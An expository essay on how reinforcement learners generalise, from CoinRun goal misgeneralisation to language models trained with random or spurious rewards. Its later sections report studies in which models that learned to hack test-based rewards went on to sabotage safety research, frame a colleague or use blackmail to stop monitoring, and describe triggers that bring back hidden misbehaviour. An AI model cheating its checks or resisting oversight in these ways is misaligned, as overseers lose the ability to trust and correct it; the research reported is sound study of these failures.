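The simplest policy to train is a table with an entry for every combination of situation and action. Each entry estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes that action in that situation. After each step, the training procedure changes only the entry the agent just used, moving it towards the reward the agent received plus the estimated value of the new situation.

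A video game has far too many possible screens to list an action for each one in a table. Engineers instead use a neural network, which calculates an action from the screen using adjustable numbers called parameters. The same parameters process every screen, so an update after one screen also changes what the network does with others, including screens it has never received. The thermostat that learns from overrides raised the same question of how far the effect of one experience should spread. In a network, the design and the training procedure determine how far it spreads, and the result is rarely obvious.

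### Ten columns and a coin

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor of ten columns that contains a coin. It can step left or right. When it reaches the coin, it earns a reward of 1 and the attempt ends. The agent and the coin can each be in any column, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 states. In training the coin is always in column 10, so the agent sees only 10 of them.

A hundred states fit in a table. Suppose each step of delay reduces the value of a reward by a tenth. After enough training, the entry for going right from column 5 is 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.66, and the entry for going left is 0.9<sup>6</sup>, or about 0.53, because a step to the left adds two steps. The agent therefore goes right. But the entries for the 90 states that did not occur in training still have their initial value, say zero. If we now put the coin in column 3, the two entries for column 5 are equal, and the agent's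 move depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program takes the first action on its list and that action is "left", the agent walks straight to the coin. If the coin is in column 7 instead, the agent walks to the left-hand wall and stays there.

This agent has enough memory to treat all 100 states separately, but it still has to act in the 90 that training left untouched. Its action there is right only if the coin is to its left. That assumption is its inductive hypothesis, and it came from the order in which the agent's actions were listed.

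A more compact policy reads only the agent's own column, and training sets its answer to "right" in every column. Another compact policy compares the agent's column with the coin's and steps towards the coin. Both earn the full reward in training, so the rewards can't be a reason to prefer either one. But with the agent in column 5 and the coin in column 3, the first goes right and the second goes left. Which policy we get depends on how the agent represents its situation and on the training procedure.

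If we leave out the states where the agent is already standing on the coin, 81 of the states it didn't meet in training call for a decision, so 2<sup>81</sup> policies, about 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>, behave perfectly in training. The rewards don't determine which of these policies is mistaken. If the engineer wanted the agent to reach the end of the corridor and used the coin only to mark the spot, then going right is what she intended and the coin-seeker has learned the wrong thing. Goodman's emeralds raised the same kind of difficulty, but a preference for natural predicates, which might exclude "grue", wouldn't help here because "go right" isn't an odd predicate.

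A small calculation shows how little it can take to change what the agent learns. Let *d* be the coin's column minus the agent's. A policy computes the score *b* + *wd*. In training, a higher score makes the agent more likely to go right. In the test, the agent goes right if the score is positive and left if it is negative. Both *b* and *w* start at zero. After a successful step to the right, a standard update raises *b* by a small amount and *w* by *d* times that amount.

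In training the coin is always to the right, so *d* runs from 1 to 9, and *w* ends up larger than *b*. When the coin is two columns to the left, the score is *b* − 2*w*, which is negative, so the agent goes left. It goes towards the coin in every other state too. Now suppose the engineer measures distance in tens of columns but keeps the levels, rewards and update rule the same. In training *d* then runs from 0.1 to 0.9, so *w* ends up smaller than *b*. When the coin is two columns to the left, the score is *b* − 0.2*w*, which is positive, so the agent goes right, as it does in every other state.

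### CoinRun

Researchers found the same ambiguity in a real video game. Karl Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) to measure how well agents cope with levels they haven't seen. The agent starts at the far left and must get past obstacles and moving enemies to a coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. A program generates an endless supply of levels. Given enough levels and training, Cobbe and colleagues' agents learned to play almost perfectly on all levels.

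But in all those levels the coin was at the right-hand end. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation. The agents kept their skill but used it to go to the wrong place, whereas an agent that ran into the first obstacle would have failed to generalise because it had lost its skill.

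Measuring this takes some care, since an agent that runs through a level will often hit the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 new levels. A crude program that only moves or jumps to the right at random collected 55.50 per cent, and the difference could easily come from the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level they show, the agent jumps up and down against the right-hand wall endlessly, with the coin in plain view behind it.

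Langosco and colleagues also found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the misgeneralisation, and that larger shares reduced it further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues got a similar improvement by spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level, after which the agent also found coins elsewhere. More of the original levels would not have separated the two goals, because in all of them the route to the coin is also the route to the end of the level.

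### Which goal did the agent learn?

The agent's behaviour fits both "go right" and "reach the wall at the end". To distinguish between these goals, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and ran through it every time, so "go right" is the better description.

The training method also trains a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead and guides the training of the policy. The critic gave high values to positions near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible, and its estimate was highest just before the agent passed through the wall. So the policy had learned "go right" and the critic "be at the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin", although they had trained together on the same levels and rewards. Such a system therefore has no single hypothesis. Its hypothesis about where to go comes from the policy, because the policy chooses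 the actions.

Langosco and colleagues propose a more general test of whether a policy is pursuing a goal. The test compares how probable a path would be if the policy were pursuing some goal from a list with how probable it would be if the policy were following an arbitrary rule from observations to actions. They tried this on hand-constructed paths in a grid of squares. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's former location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that mostly wandered at random, as if the agent had memorised one route and lost it. The calculation also gives a probability for each goal on the list. But somebody has to draw up the list, and Langosco and colleagues say a useful one is hard to define for large environments.

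### How much variety is enough

The CoinRun results left open how common the revealing levels have to be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) partly answers this with a theorem. It calls a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly by the right one. Suppose such levels make up 1 per cent of training, and the reward for a level lies between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere then loses at most 0.01 on average. Real training never finds the exact optimum, and if it stops within 0.01 of the best possible score, it can produce this agent, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

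In their experiments, a simulated mouse learned to find cheese that was nearly always in the top left corner of a maze. With ordinary training, the mouse kept going to the corner until about 10 per cent of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. When the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, exceptions in 1 per cent of the levels were enough. Together with the 2 per cent in CoinRun, these results suggest that the threshold depends on how easily the network learns each goal.

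They then tried a method that trains more often on levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning the gap between its reward and the reward of the best policy for that level. An agent that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so the rare levels with the cheese elsewhere soon become common in training. In the corner maze, this method produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1 per cent of the levels in the original mix were distinguishing levels, and some versions needed fewer.

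In the ideal case, the method comes with a guarantee. Since the agent can see the whole level, a single policy could in principle be perfect on every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that minimum loses at most 0.01 on *every* level, and therefore on any mixture of levels it might meet later. Like the guarantees for concept learners, this justification is relative to a model. It covers only the levels that the engineer's generator can produce, and it assumes that the reward is reliable in the unusual ones. If the generator never moves the cheese and the method can't edit the levels to move it, the agent will never train on a level where the cheese is somewhere else. Regret is also hard to estimate. In a game with keys and chests, one version of the method did worse than ordinary training because it misjudged how much reward was available.

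Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ask instead whether one can predict which goal an agent will learn. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in a maze, such as a red cross or a black ring. Some agents had one goal throughout, and others switched to a second goal halfway. Each agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, many of them new to it, in 100 mazes per pair. Training had never rewarded choosing one object over another, but the agents' choices were still fairly predictable. Brown and Young used three quarters of the pairs to give each object a single score for each agent. These scores predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs.

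After the second stage of training, the agents usually still placed some value on features of the first goal, even if the second goal lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more, which limited how much they valued the other features. For instance, an agent trained to reach a red cross and then a red ring tends to value rings less than it would have if the first goal had not been red. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences substantially. Brown and Young built a small model that simulates how training raises or lowers the value of each feature. It predicted the agents' preferences well, including those of agents with kinds of training it had not been fitted to.

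This is progress in describing a learner's inductive bias, though all the results come from small mazes. Their agents also tended to follow shape more than colour, in line with earlier work on image networks. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in one of their tests. An agent that had learned to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 per cent of the time. So one can't assume that a network will prefer shapes. And predicting which goal an agent will carry into new mazes doesn't show whether that goal is the right one.

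### Not knowing which level this is

So far the agent has stuck to one hypothesis. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) argues that this is itself a mistake when there are few training levels. In its example, a robot has to feed the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures until it sees otters, which works 95 per cent of the time, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot trains on the same few zoos repeatedly and learns to read their maps perfectly, so the map is the better method in all of them. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95 per cent of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek.

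The map shows where the otters are, so in one sense the robot can observe everything it needs, but it doesn't know how to read the map. Ghosh and colleagues treat how to read the map as a hidden fact about the world. Many possible environments fit the training levels, and the robot doesn't know which of them it is in at test time. The best policy is the one with the highest average reward over all these environments, weighted by their probabilities. It can differ from the best policy for training, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that it may even include actions that are not the best in *any* of the possible environments.

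Such a policy usually needs memory. In one of their experiments, an agent had to keep guessing what a picture of a piece of clothing showed until it got the answer right. Standard training produced an agent that made the same guess every time, so if its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it never got the answer. Suppose a new picture is a shirt with probability 0.8 and a coat with probability 0.2. An agent that always says "shirt" will be stuck forever one time in five. An agent that says "shirt" first and "coat" second makes only 0.2 wrong guesses on average. If the agent can't remember its last guess, it should choose at random, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.8 and 0.2. It then says "shirt" two thirds of the time and makes 0.8 wrong guesses on average.

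To apply this to the corridor, suppose the agent is in column 5, the coin is in column 3, and the reward is either at the coin, with probability *q*, or in column 10, where it always was in training. If the agent tries the coin first, it finds the reward after 2 steps, or after 9 if it has to turn back. If it tries column 10 first, it needs 5 steps, or 12 if it has to turn back. Trying the coin first takes fewer steps on average whenever *q* is above 2/7. In either order, the agent needs one bit of memory to record that it has already tried one of the places. The agent that jumped forever against the wall in CoinRun would have done better with a policy that tried both places, even if it had assigned a low probability to the reward being at the coin.

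This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but it requires an initial value for *q*. Both possibilities predict the same rewards in every training level, so training doesn't change that value, just as observing green emeralds doesn't change the odds of grue. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the corresponding assumption in their own result, where the policy with the highest average is the best one for new levels if the prior probabilities are correct.

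Their practical method trains four policies on different random selections of the training levels instead of choosing a prior directly. It discourages large differences between the policies, then combines them in a way that keeps any action that at least one of them favours. With 200 training levels, the combination did better on new levels than a standard agent in three games out of four and about equally well in the fourth. However, if the coin is at the right-hand end in all 200 levels, it is also there in every selection, so there is no particular reason for the four policies to differ in how they respond to the coin.

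Armstrong and colleagues got further in CoinRun by letting their agent look at the test levels. Without receiving any reward there, their algorithm produced two candidate goals, which amounted to reaching the coin and reaching the end. A person looked at one picture of each and chose the coin. After further training towards that goal, the agent collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of new levels, compared with 65.42 per cent for an agent that pursued both goals equally without human input. These figures deserve some caution because the algorithm is proprietary and its owners reported them. The algorithm could find both goals in the data, but choosing between them took one more bit of information, which the data did not contain and the person supplied.

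### A world bigger than the agent

The trouble with coins may also arise in environments much larger than a corridor with 100 states. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, that in many learning problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. In such a problem the agent may lack the capacity to learn the best fixed policy. It should then use its capacity for its current situation, and keep changing as its surroundings change. For example, a delivery robot that can store only one district's streets should forget the last district when it moves to the next.

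The big world hypothesis is that in many problems, no policy the agent has room for is good enough to settle on. This is a stronger claim than the counting premise in the argument from finiteness, which is only that a learner can't store a separate response for every history. A learner with that limit could still have room for a perfect policy. For example, the walker who steps towards the coin needs only one comparison.

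Abel and colleagues define continual reinforcement learning as any problem in which the best agents never stop learning. They count an agent as having stopped if it eventually settles for good on one policy from a chosen set of basic policies. Whether an agent has stopped therefore depends on the set, and they prove that any agent can be described in infinitely many ways as switching between simpler ones. A similar difficulty arises in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*.

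Another approach measures how much extra capacity improves performance. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024), Kumar and colleagues require a test environment for such agents to have no diminishing returns, so that a much larger agent always does substantially better than a smaller one. Our corridor fails this test because stepping towards the coin is already the best policy, and a larger agent can't improve on it.

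Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object to imposing a limit on the agent's memory or computing power. Such limits can be arbitrary, and they rule out the larger networks that have brought much of the progress in machine learning. Lewandowski and colleagues prefer to put the agent inside its environment. One suitable environment is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its eight neighbours. The grid can carry out any computation, so in principle some finite patch of cells could be an agent. However large the patch is, the grid around it is larger, so the agent is always limited without anyone having to choose the limit.

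They also prove that a limited agent of this kind must keep learning to do well, but this depends on what counts as doing well. Their measure rewards behaviour that becomes more and more complex while remaining predictable from the agent's own past, which an agent that stops learning can't keep up. A thermostat is also far smaller than the world around it, but if its job is to keep one room at 19 degrees, it may never need to learn anything more. So being small and embedded doesn't by itself make constant learning necessary.

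Some researchers expect the world to be more manageable than the big world hypothesis suggests. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts that hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, which holds that different networks come to represent the world in the same way as they improve. If this convergence continues, simulators learned from data may converge on whatever process generates reality, and an agent trained in them should work in the real world without further learning. One reply in defense of the big world hypothesis is that more computing power also produces more complex agents, and a simulator would have to include them because they are part of the world.

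Both are empirical forecasts, and evidence could eventually favour either, but they have little bearing on Hume's question, because networks that agree on everything observed so far could all be wrong about what comes next.

### More data, larger networks and further learning

More data helps if it includes cases in which the candidate goals lead to different rewards. The 2,000 levels with a misplaced coin distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end of the level, which the 98,000 ordinary levels could not do. To collect such cases deliberately, someone has to suspect that the agent may be heading for the end of the level instead of the coin, or use a method that searches for failures among levels where the two can differ. Any finite set of levels also leaves some differences untested. If every coin in training was yellow, placing the coins randomly rules out "go right" but not "go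 to the coin unless it is blue".

A larger network can represent more policies. This helps when the smaller network can't represent a good one, for example because it can't read the coin's column at all. But if a network can already represent both "go right" and "go to the coin", the choice between them depends on what favours one over the other, and extra parameters only add more policies that fit the same levels. They may also change which of these policies training finds first, which could help or hurt.

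Making a network larger doesn't guarantee that it will keep learning, either. Lewandowski and colleagues found that the usual nonlinear deep networks struggled to keep adapting in their test, while simpler linear networks adapted better the larger they were.

Continued learning can correct a wrong goal if the agent keeps receiving rewards and acts in a way that exposes the mistake. An agent that goes right 99 per cent of the time and left 1 per cent will rarely discover a coin two columns to its left, because the chance that its first two steps take it there is one in 10,000. Its attempts end at the right-hand wall without reward, which is evidence that something is wrong but doesn't show what to do instead. Brown and Young's results also suggest that the new goal may not fully replace the old one.

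Sometimes an agent can learn about its environment only by risking a permanent loss. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* describes an environment, due to Marcus Hutter, in which an agent that first goes left is in heaven for ever and one that first goes right is in hell for ever. In a second environment the directions are reversed. If the second has a probability of 0.6, the agent should go right, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of hell. An agent that doesn't trust these probabilities could toss a fair coin, but no policy can keep the chance of hell below one half in both environments. A larger memory wouldn't help, because the agent has observed nothing before its first step.

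## Language models trained by reinforcement

Unlike the CoinRun agents, which learned everything from the game, a language model has usually learned from trillions of words before it receives its first reward. This earlier training strongly affects how it generalises from the rewards.

### More prompts than memory

A language model continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000<sup>1,000</sup>, or 10<sup>5,000</sup>, possible prompts of 1,000 tokens. A model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each holds 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits. Choosing a yes-or-no answer independently for each prompt takes one bit per prompt, or 10<sup>5,000</sup> bits in total, so the model's answers can vary independently on at most 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> prompts.

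Nearly all possible prompts are gibberish, but leaving them out doesn't help much. If a writer had ten sensible choices at every tenth token and no choice in between, there would still be 10<sup>100</sup> prompts.

Developers set the parameters in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of texts. Developers may then train it by imitation (supervised fine-tuning), which raises the probability of answers that people or other models have written. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that earn higher rewards more likely. For mathematics and code, a program can compute the reward by checking the final answer or running tests.

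### How a reward reaches other prompts

One common procedure is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model produces several answers to the same problem, and each gets a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is about 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.58. If all four get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them.

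Training then changes the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely. For each parameter, we can calculate how quickly a small increase would raise the logarithm of an answer's probability. The list of these rates is the answer's gradient, *g*. In its simplest form, an update adds *ηAg* to the parameters, where *A* is the advantage and *η* is a small step size. Now take an answer to a different prompt, with gradient *g*′. The logarithm of its probability changes by approximately

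*ηA*(*g* · *g*′),

where *g* · *g*′ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

Suppose a model has only three parameters, *ηA* is 0.05, and the rewarded answer has gradient (2, 1, 0). An answer to a second prompt, with gradient (1, 0, 1), becomes about 10 per cent more likely, and an answer to a third, with gradient (−1, 0, 3), becomes about 10 per cent less likely, although the model received no reward on either prompt. So the model groups prompts by degree, as Shepard found animals do with stimuli.

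The gradients depend on the parameters at the time of the update. Pretraining has already set those parameters, so it largely determines which other prompts the model will respond to differently after a reward. Earlier training therefore supplies most of the inductive bias, though the network's design and the update rule also contribute.

### Random and wrong rewards

Researchers can gauge how much earlier training contributes by giving a model rewards that contain no useful information. Shao, Li and colleagues did this in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. They trained it for 300 steps on DeepScaleR, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested it on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. Before this training, the model solved 49.4 per cent of the test problems. The table shows how much it improved with each kind of reward.

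| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own 64 earlier answers | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, with probability one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. But when Shao and colleagues trained models from two other families, Meta's Llama 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, random and wrong rewards generally improved the models little or made them worse.

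They traced part of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code. Before the training, the model did this in 65 per cent of its answers, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. It was right in 60.9 per cent of the answers with code and 28 per cent of those without. Random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 95.6 per cent. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

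A closely related model, Qwen2.5-7B, already used code in 92.2 per cent of its answers but did better without it. Rewarding wrong answers improved both this model and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose earlier training was different. It made Qwen2.5-7B use code less often and Qwen2.5-Math-7B use it more often.

Random rewards should raise an answer's probability as often as they lower it, so it is puzzling that they have any consistent effect. In a revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this effect to GRPO's limit on how far one round of updates can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, a token with probability 0.5 can rise only to 0.6. A token with probability 0.85 would reach the limit only at 1.02, which is impossible, so the limit never stops it from rising. On their account, random rewards therefore slightly favour whatever the model already tends to do.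 When they removed the limit, some runs improved and others got worse, apparently by chance.

### Leaked problems and the reply

The most serious objection is that Qwen's developers may have accidentally trained it on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6 per cent of cases and correctly answered 53.6 per cent of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a newer set of problems, neither model reproduced any of the missing text.

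Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that could not have leaked into the training data. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, rewarding answers at random gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that random rewards had mostly helped the model retrieve answers it had memorised. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports this view by identifying layers of the network that seem to switch the model from reasoning to recall.

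The starting score was also too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher before training without the official chat format, so part of its later gain came from adapting to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that reinforcement should at least improve on the model's original performance with a simple, well-chosen prompt.

However, leakage does not explain all the gains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, also found gains from random rewards in Llama models and in QwQ, another Alibaba model. They calculate that the limit on updates is too weak to give a useful signal, and suggest that strong models gain because few of their wrong answers are rewarded by chance. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic task, so the match between model and task seems to matter more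 than which model is used.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that earlier training matters. It compares two checkpoints, or saved versions, of the same OLMo 2 model. The earlier one had been trained on 3,896 billion tokens, and the later one on another 5 billion from a more carefully chosen mixture. At the start, the earlier checkpoint solved 2.5 per cent of a set of newly generated arithmetic problems, and the later one solved 13.5 per cent. Mao and colleagues had each checkpoint write a set of answers, gave the answers random rewards, and trained both checkpoints on the same answers and rewards. The table gives the average gain in percentage points over 16 runs.

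| Source of the answers | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later checkpoint | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of answers. Wrong answers rewarded by chance can't explain this, because both learners had the same number of them. Memorised answers can't explain it either, because the problems were new.

The prompt also affected the results. When Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, random rewards raised one checkpoint's score from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent in the best run. When they removed the instruction as well, the score never rose above 23 per cent.

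These results are less stable than the best runs suggest. In a separate experiment, the later checkpoint produced new answers as it learned and gained an average of 26.8 points, but that gain came mainly from four of eight runs. Across twelve checkpoints from this stage of training, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that same gain. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, treats the cause of the original gains as an open question because the studies used different prompts, models and update limits.

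The exact cause matters less for the argument about finite learners, because memorised answers, a habit of writing code and half-learned arithmetic all come from earlier training. Mao and colleagues prove that random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so the rewards could not have taught the models any mathematics.

### Cheating that spreads

In the random-reward experiments, models were trained and tested on mathematics. In other experiments, researchers reward one narrow fault and then check whether this affects the model's behavior in unrelated situations. The fault is often reward hacking, getting the reward without doing the task, for example by making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

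In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a study of reward hacking in environments the company had used for real training. Models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, although nobody had rewarded them for this.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect in a model outside Anthropic, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt hinted at two ways to cheat. A program could end before the tests ran, or it could recognise the test inputs and return the expected output. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it did so almost every time by the end of training.

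Jose and Stastny then tested the models in situations unrelated to passing tests. In one, the model worked as a trading assistant and could extend its influence by inventing a legal violation and blaming a colleague. In another, it could use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system to monitor it. They combined these results with ratings of 101 staged conversations into a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for worse behaviour. The cheating models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 in separate runs. Their scores rose as they learned to cheat, while runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise.

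The size of the effect varies between models, and learning to cheat on code doesn't always make a model behave badly in general. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the Anthropic study with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They got the models to cheat consistently, but the rates of wider misbehaviour were low. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes another case in which cheating did not lead to severe misbehaviour elsewhere.

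The tendency to cheat can come from earlier training. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, 2026) describes a task in which a model can either solve a number puzzle or tamper with the program that checks its solution. The model learned to cheat from imitation training in which only 1 per cent of the examples showed cheating, and the cheating reappeared during reinforcement.

### The same cheating with permission

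A third kind of experiment, called inoculation prompting, keeps the rewarded behaviour and changes only its description in the training prompt. During training, researchers instruct the model to produce the unwanted behaviour or tell it that the behaviour is acceptable. They remove this instruction before testing.

Jose and Stastny added a statement that the only goal was to pass the tests and that "reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The tests and rewards stayed the same, and the model still learned to cheat. But in the unrelated situations it now behaved much like models that had never learned to cheat. Anthropic's study had found the same effect. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit, though commenters on their post agreed that the low rates of misbehaviour and wide error bars make this result hard to interpret.

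This experiment bears more directly on the argument from finiteness than the others do. The model might learn any of at least three rules from being rewarded for cheating.

- Do whatever passes the tests in programming tasks.
- Disregard what people want whenever that pays.
- Do what the instructions permit.

Without the added statement, the first two rules both lead to cheating on the training problems, but only the second would lead a trading assistant to frame a colleague. With the statement, the third rule also leads to cheating, and that rule is close to what the model had already learned to do. As in CoinRun, the reward can't determine which rule the model will carry over to trading, but the added statement changes which new situations the model treats like the training problems.

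These rules describe possible behaviour, and nobody has found them in the parameters. The experiment changes the prompts as well as their effects, so it doesn't show that identical evidence can lead to different generalisations. The CoinRun experiments and Mao and colleagues' checkpoints are better evidence of that. Inoculation does show that rewarding the same behaviour on the same problems can produce different behaviour elsewhere, and that a developer can influence the outcome with a single sentence.

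Part of the explanation, at least in imitation training, may be that a model learns little from an example of behaviour the prompt already produces. When a model learns to copy one of two responses, the push towards that response is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model already assigns to it. Suppose a model gives brief answers 10 per cent of the time by default and 90 per cent of the time when the prompt asks for brevity. A brief example then pushes the model towards brevity nine times as hard without the request as with it.

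Wichers and colleagues tested a prediction of this kind in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). They trained a model on playful, brief answers, aiming to teach it playfulness but not brevity. When the training prompts asked for brief answers, the model kept almost all of the playfulness without becoming brief on ordinary prompts. The more strongly a prompt produced a trait before training, the better it tended to stop the model from acquiring that trait. They also found that inoculation could make a trait less common than intended.

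### Behaviour that a prompt can bring back

Inoculated models can still learn the unwanted behaviour. Tan and colleagues, in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), trained models on code with hidden security flaws and added an instruction to be malicious and evil. The trained models rarely misbehaved with ordinary prompts but readily did so when told "You are evil". Even telling them that they write insecure code had some effect.

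Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, show how narrow these conditions can be. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were harmless. When 20 per cent of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no harmful answers to a standard set of questions unrelated to cooking. But when they changed a remark about being bored on a road trip to one about a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's replies were harmful.

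In another experiment, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With 20 per cent insecure code, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time in a standard test. When the prompt asked for the same answers formatted as Python text, the rate was 22.3 per cent.

Dubiński and colleagues found that after inoculation, prompts resembling the added instruction could bring back bad behaviour, even prompts that were harmless or had the opposite meaning. The effect was weaker when the model trained on its own answers or on answers that included reasoning. Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, so inoculation may work better there than in most of their experiments.

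These models have learned to treat some prompts differently, but the boundary is not where the developer wanted it. As with green and grue, "behave well" and "behave well unless the prompt looks like Python" both fit the results of the standard test. But here developers can look for the boundary by changing the prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found several triggers by starting from the features of the training data.

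### Reinforcement and imitation

Both reinforcement and imitation have produced unexpected generalisations. In a widely cited paper, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Chu and colleagues claim that reinforcement generalises better. They compared the two methods on an arithmetic task and a visual navigation task, then changed the rules or the images. Models trained by reinforcement coped better, while models trained by imitation tended to keep following the old rules. But the models needed some imitation training before reinforcement, because otherwise they didn't produce answers in a stable format.

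It makes sense that reinforcement sometimes has this advantage. Imitation trains a model to reproduce somebody else's exact words, including details that don't matter. With reinforcement, the model learns to favour some of its own answers, so it can often earn the reward with smaller changes to what it already does. Dubiński and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since imitation caused less hidden misbehaviour when the examples were the model's own.

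Later work makes the difference between reinforcement and imitation look less fundamental. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks to training data to explain the gap in models that handle both images and text, and tries to close it by filtering the examples used for imitation. It also notes that small models can reason better after imitating a stronger model than after reinforcement. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, imitation with the numbers hidden worked best at roughly the same stage of training as random rewards, so this timing isn't specific to reinforcement.

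Some of the apparent generalisation may also come from the answer format. A grading program built to read a single letter may mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes a full sentence. A model that has learned the right format will score higher in subjects it never trained on without knowing any more about them. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) investigates how much this contributes to reinforcement's gains outside the training subjects. Shao and colleagues' gain of 13.8 points from rewarding any answer in a box suggests that format can matter a good deal.

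Broader generalisation isn't always better. A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks and then deceives people at work has generalised widely. Whether reinforcement generalises well depends on what the model carries over and to which situations, not just on the training method.

### Measuring the bias before training

The result of training can be predictable even when the reward fits many different generalisations. Wichers and colleagues could predict the effects of inoculation from the untrained model's answers to a few prompts, much as Brown and Young could predict which objects a maze agent would prefer. In both cases, the researchers learned something about the learner's bias that the rewards alone did not show.

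Mao and colleagues suggest using random rewards as a similar test of what a model is ready to learn. Its current score can be a poor guide. Two OLMo 2 checkpoints each solved 3.5 per cent of the arithmetic problems, but after training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5 per cent in its best run and the other 55 per cent. Correct rewards became useful earlier in pretraining than random ones. The test requires many runs because results vary so much between them. It shows how much a model can improve on a particular task, but not how it will behave on every other task.

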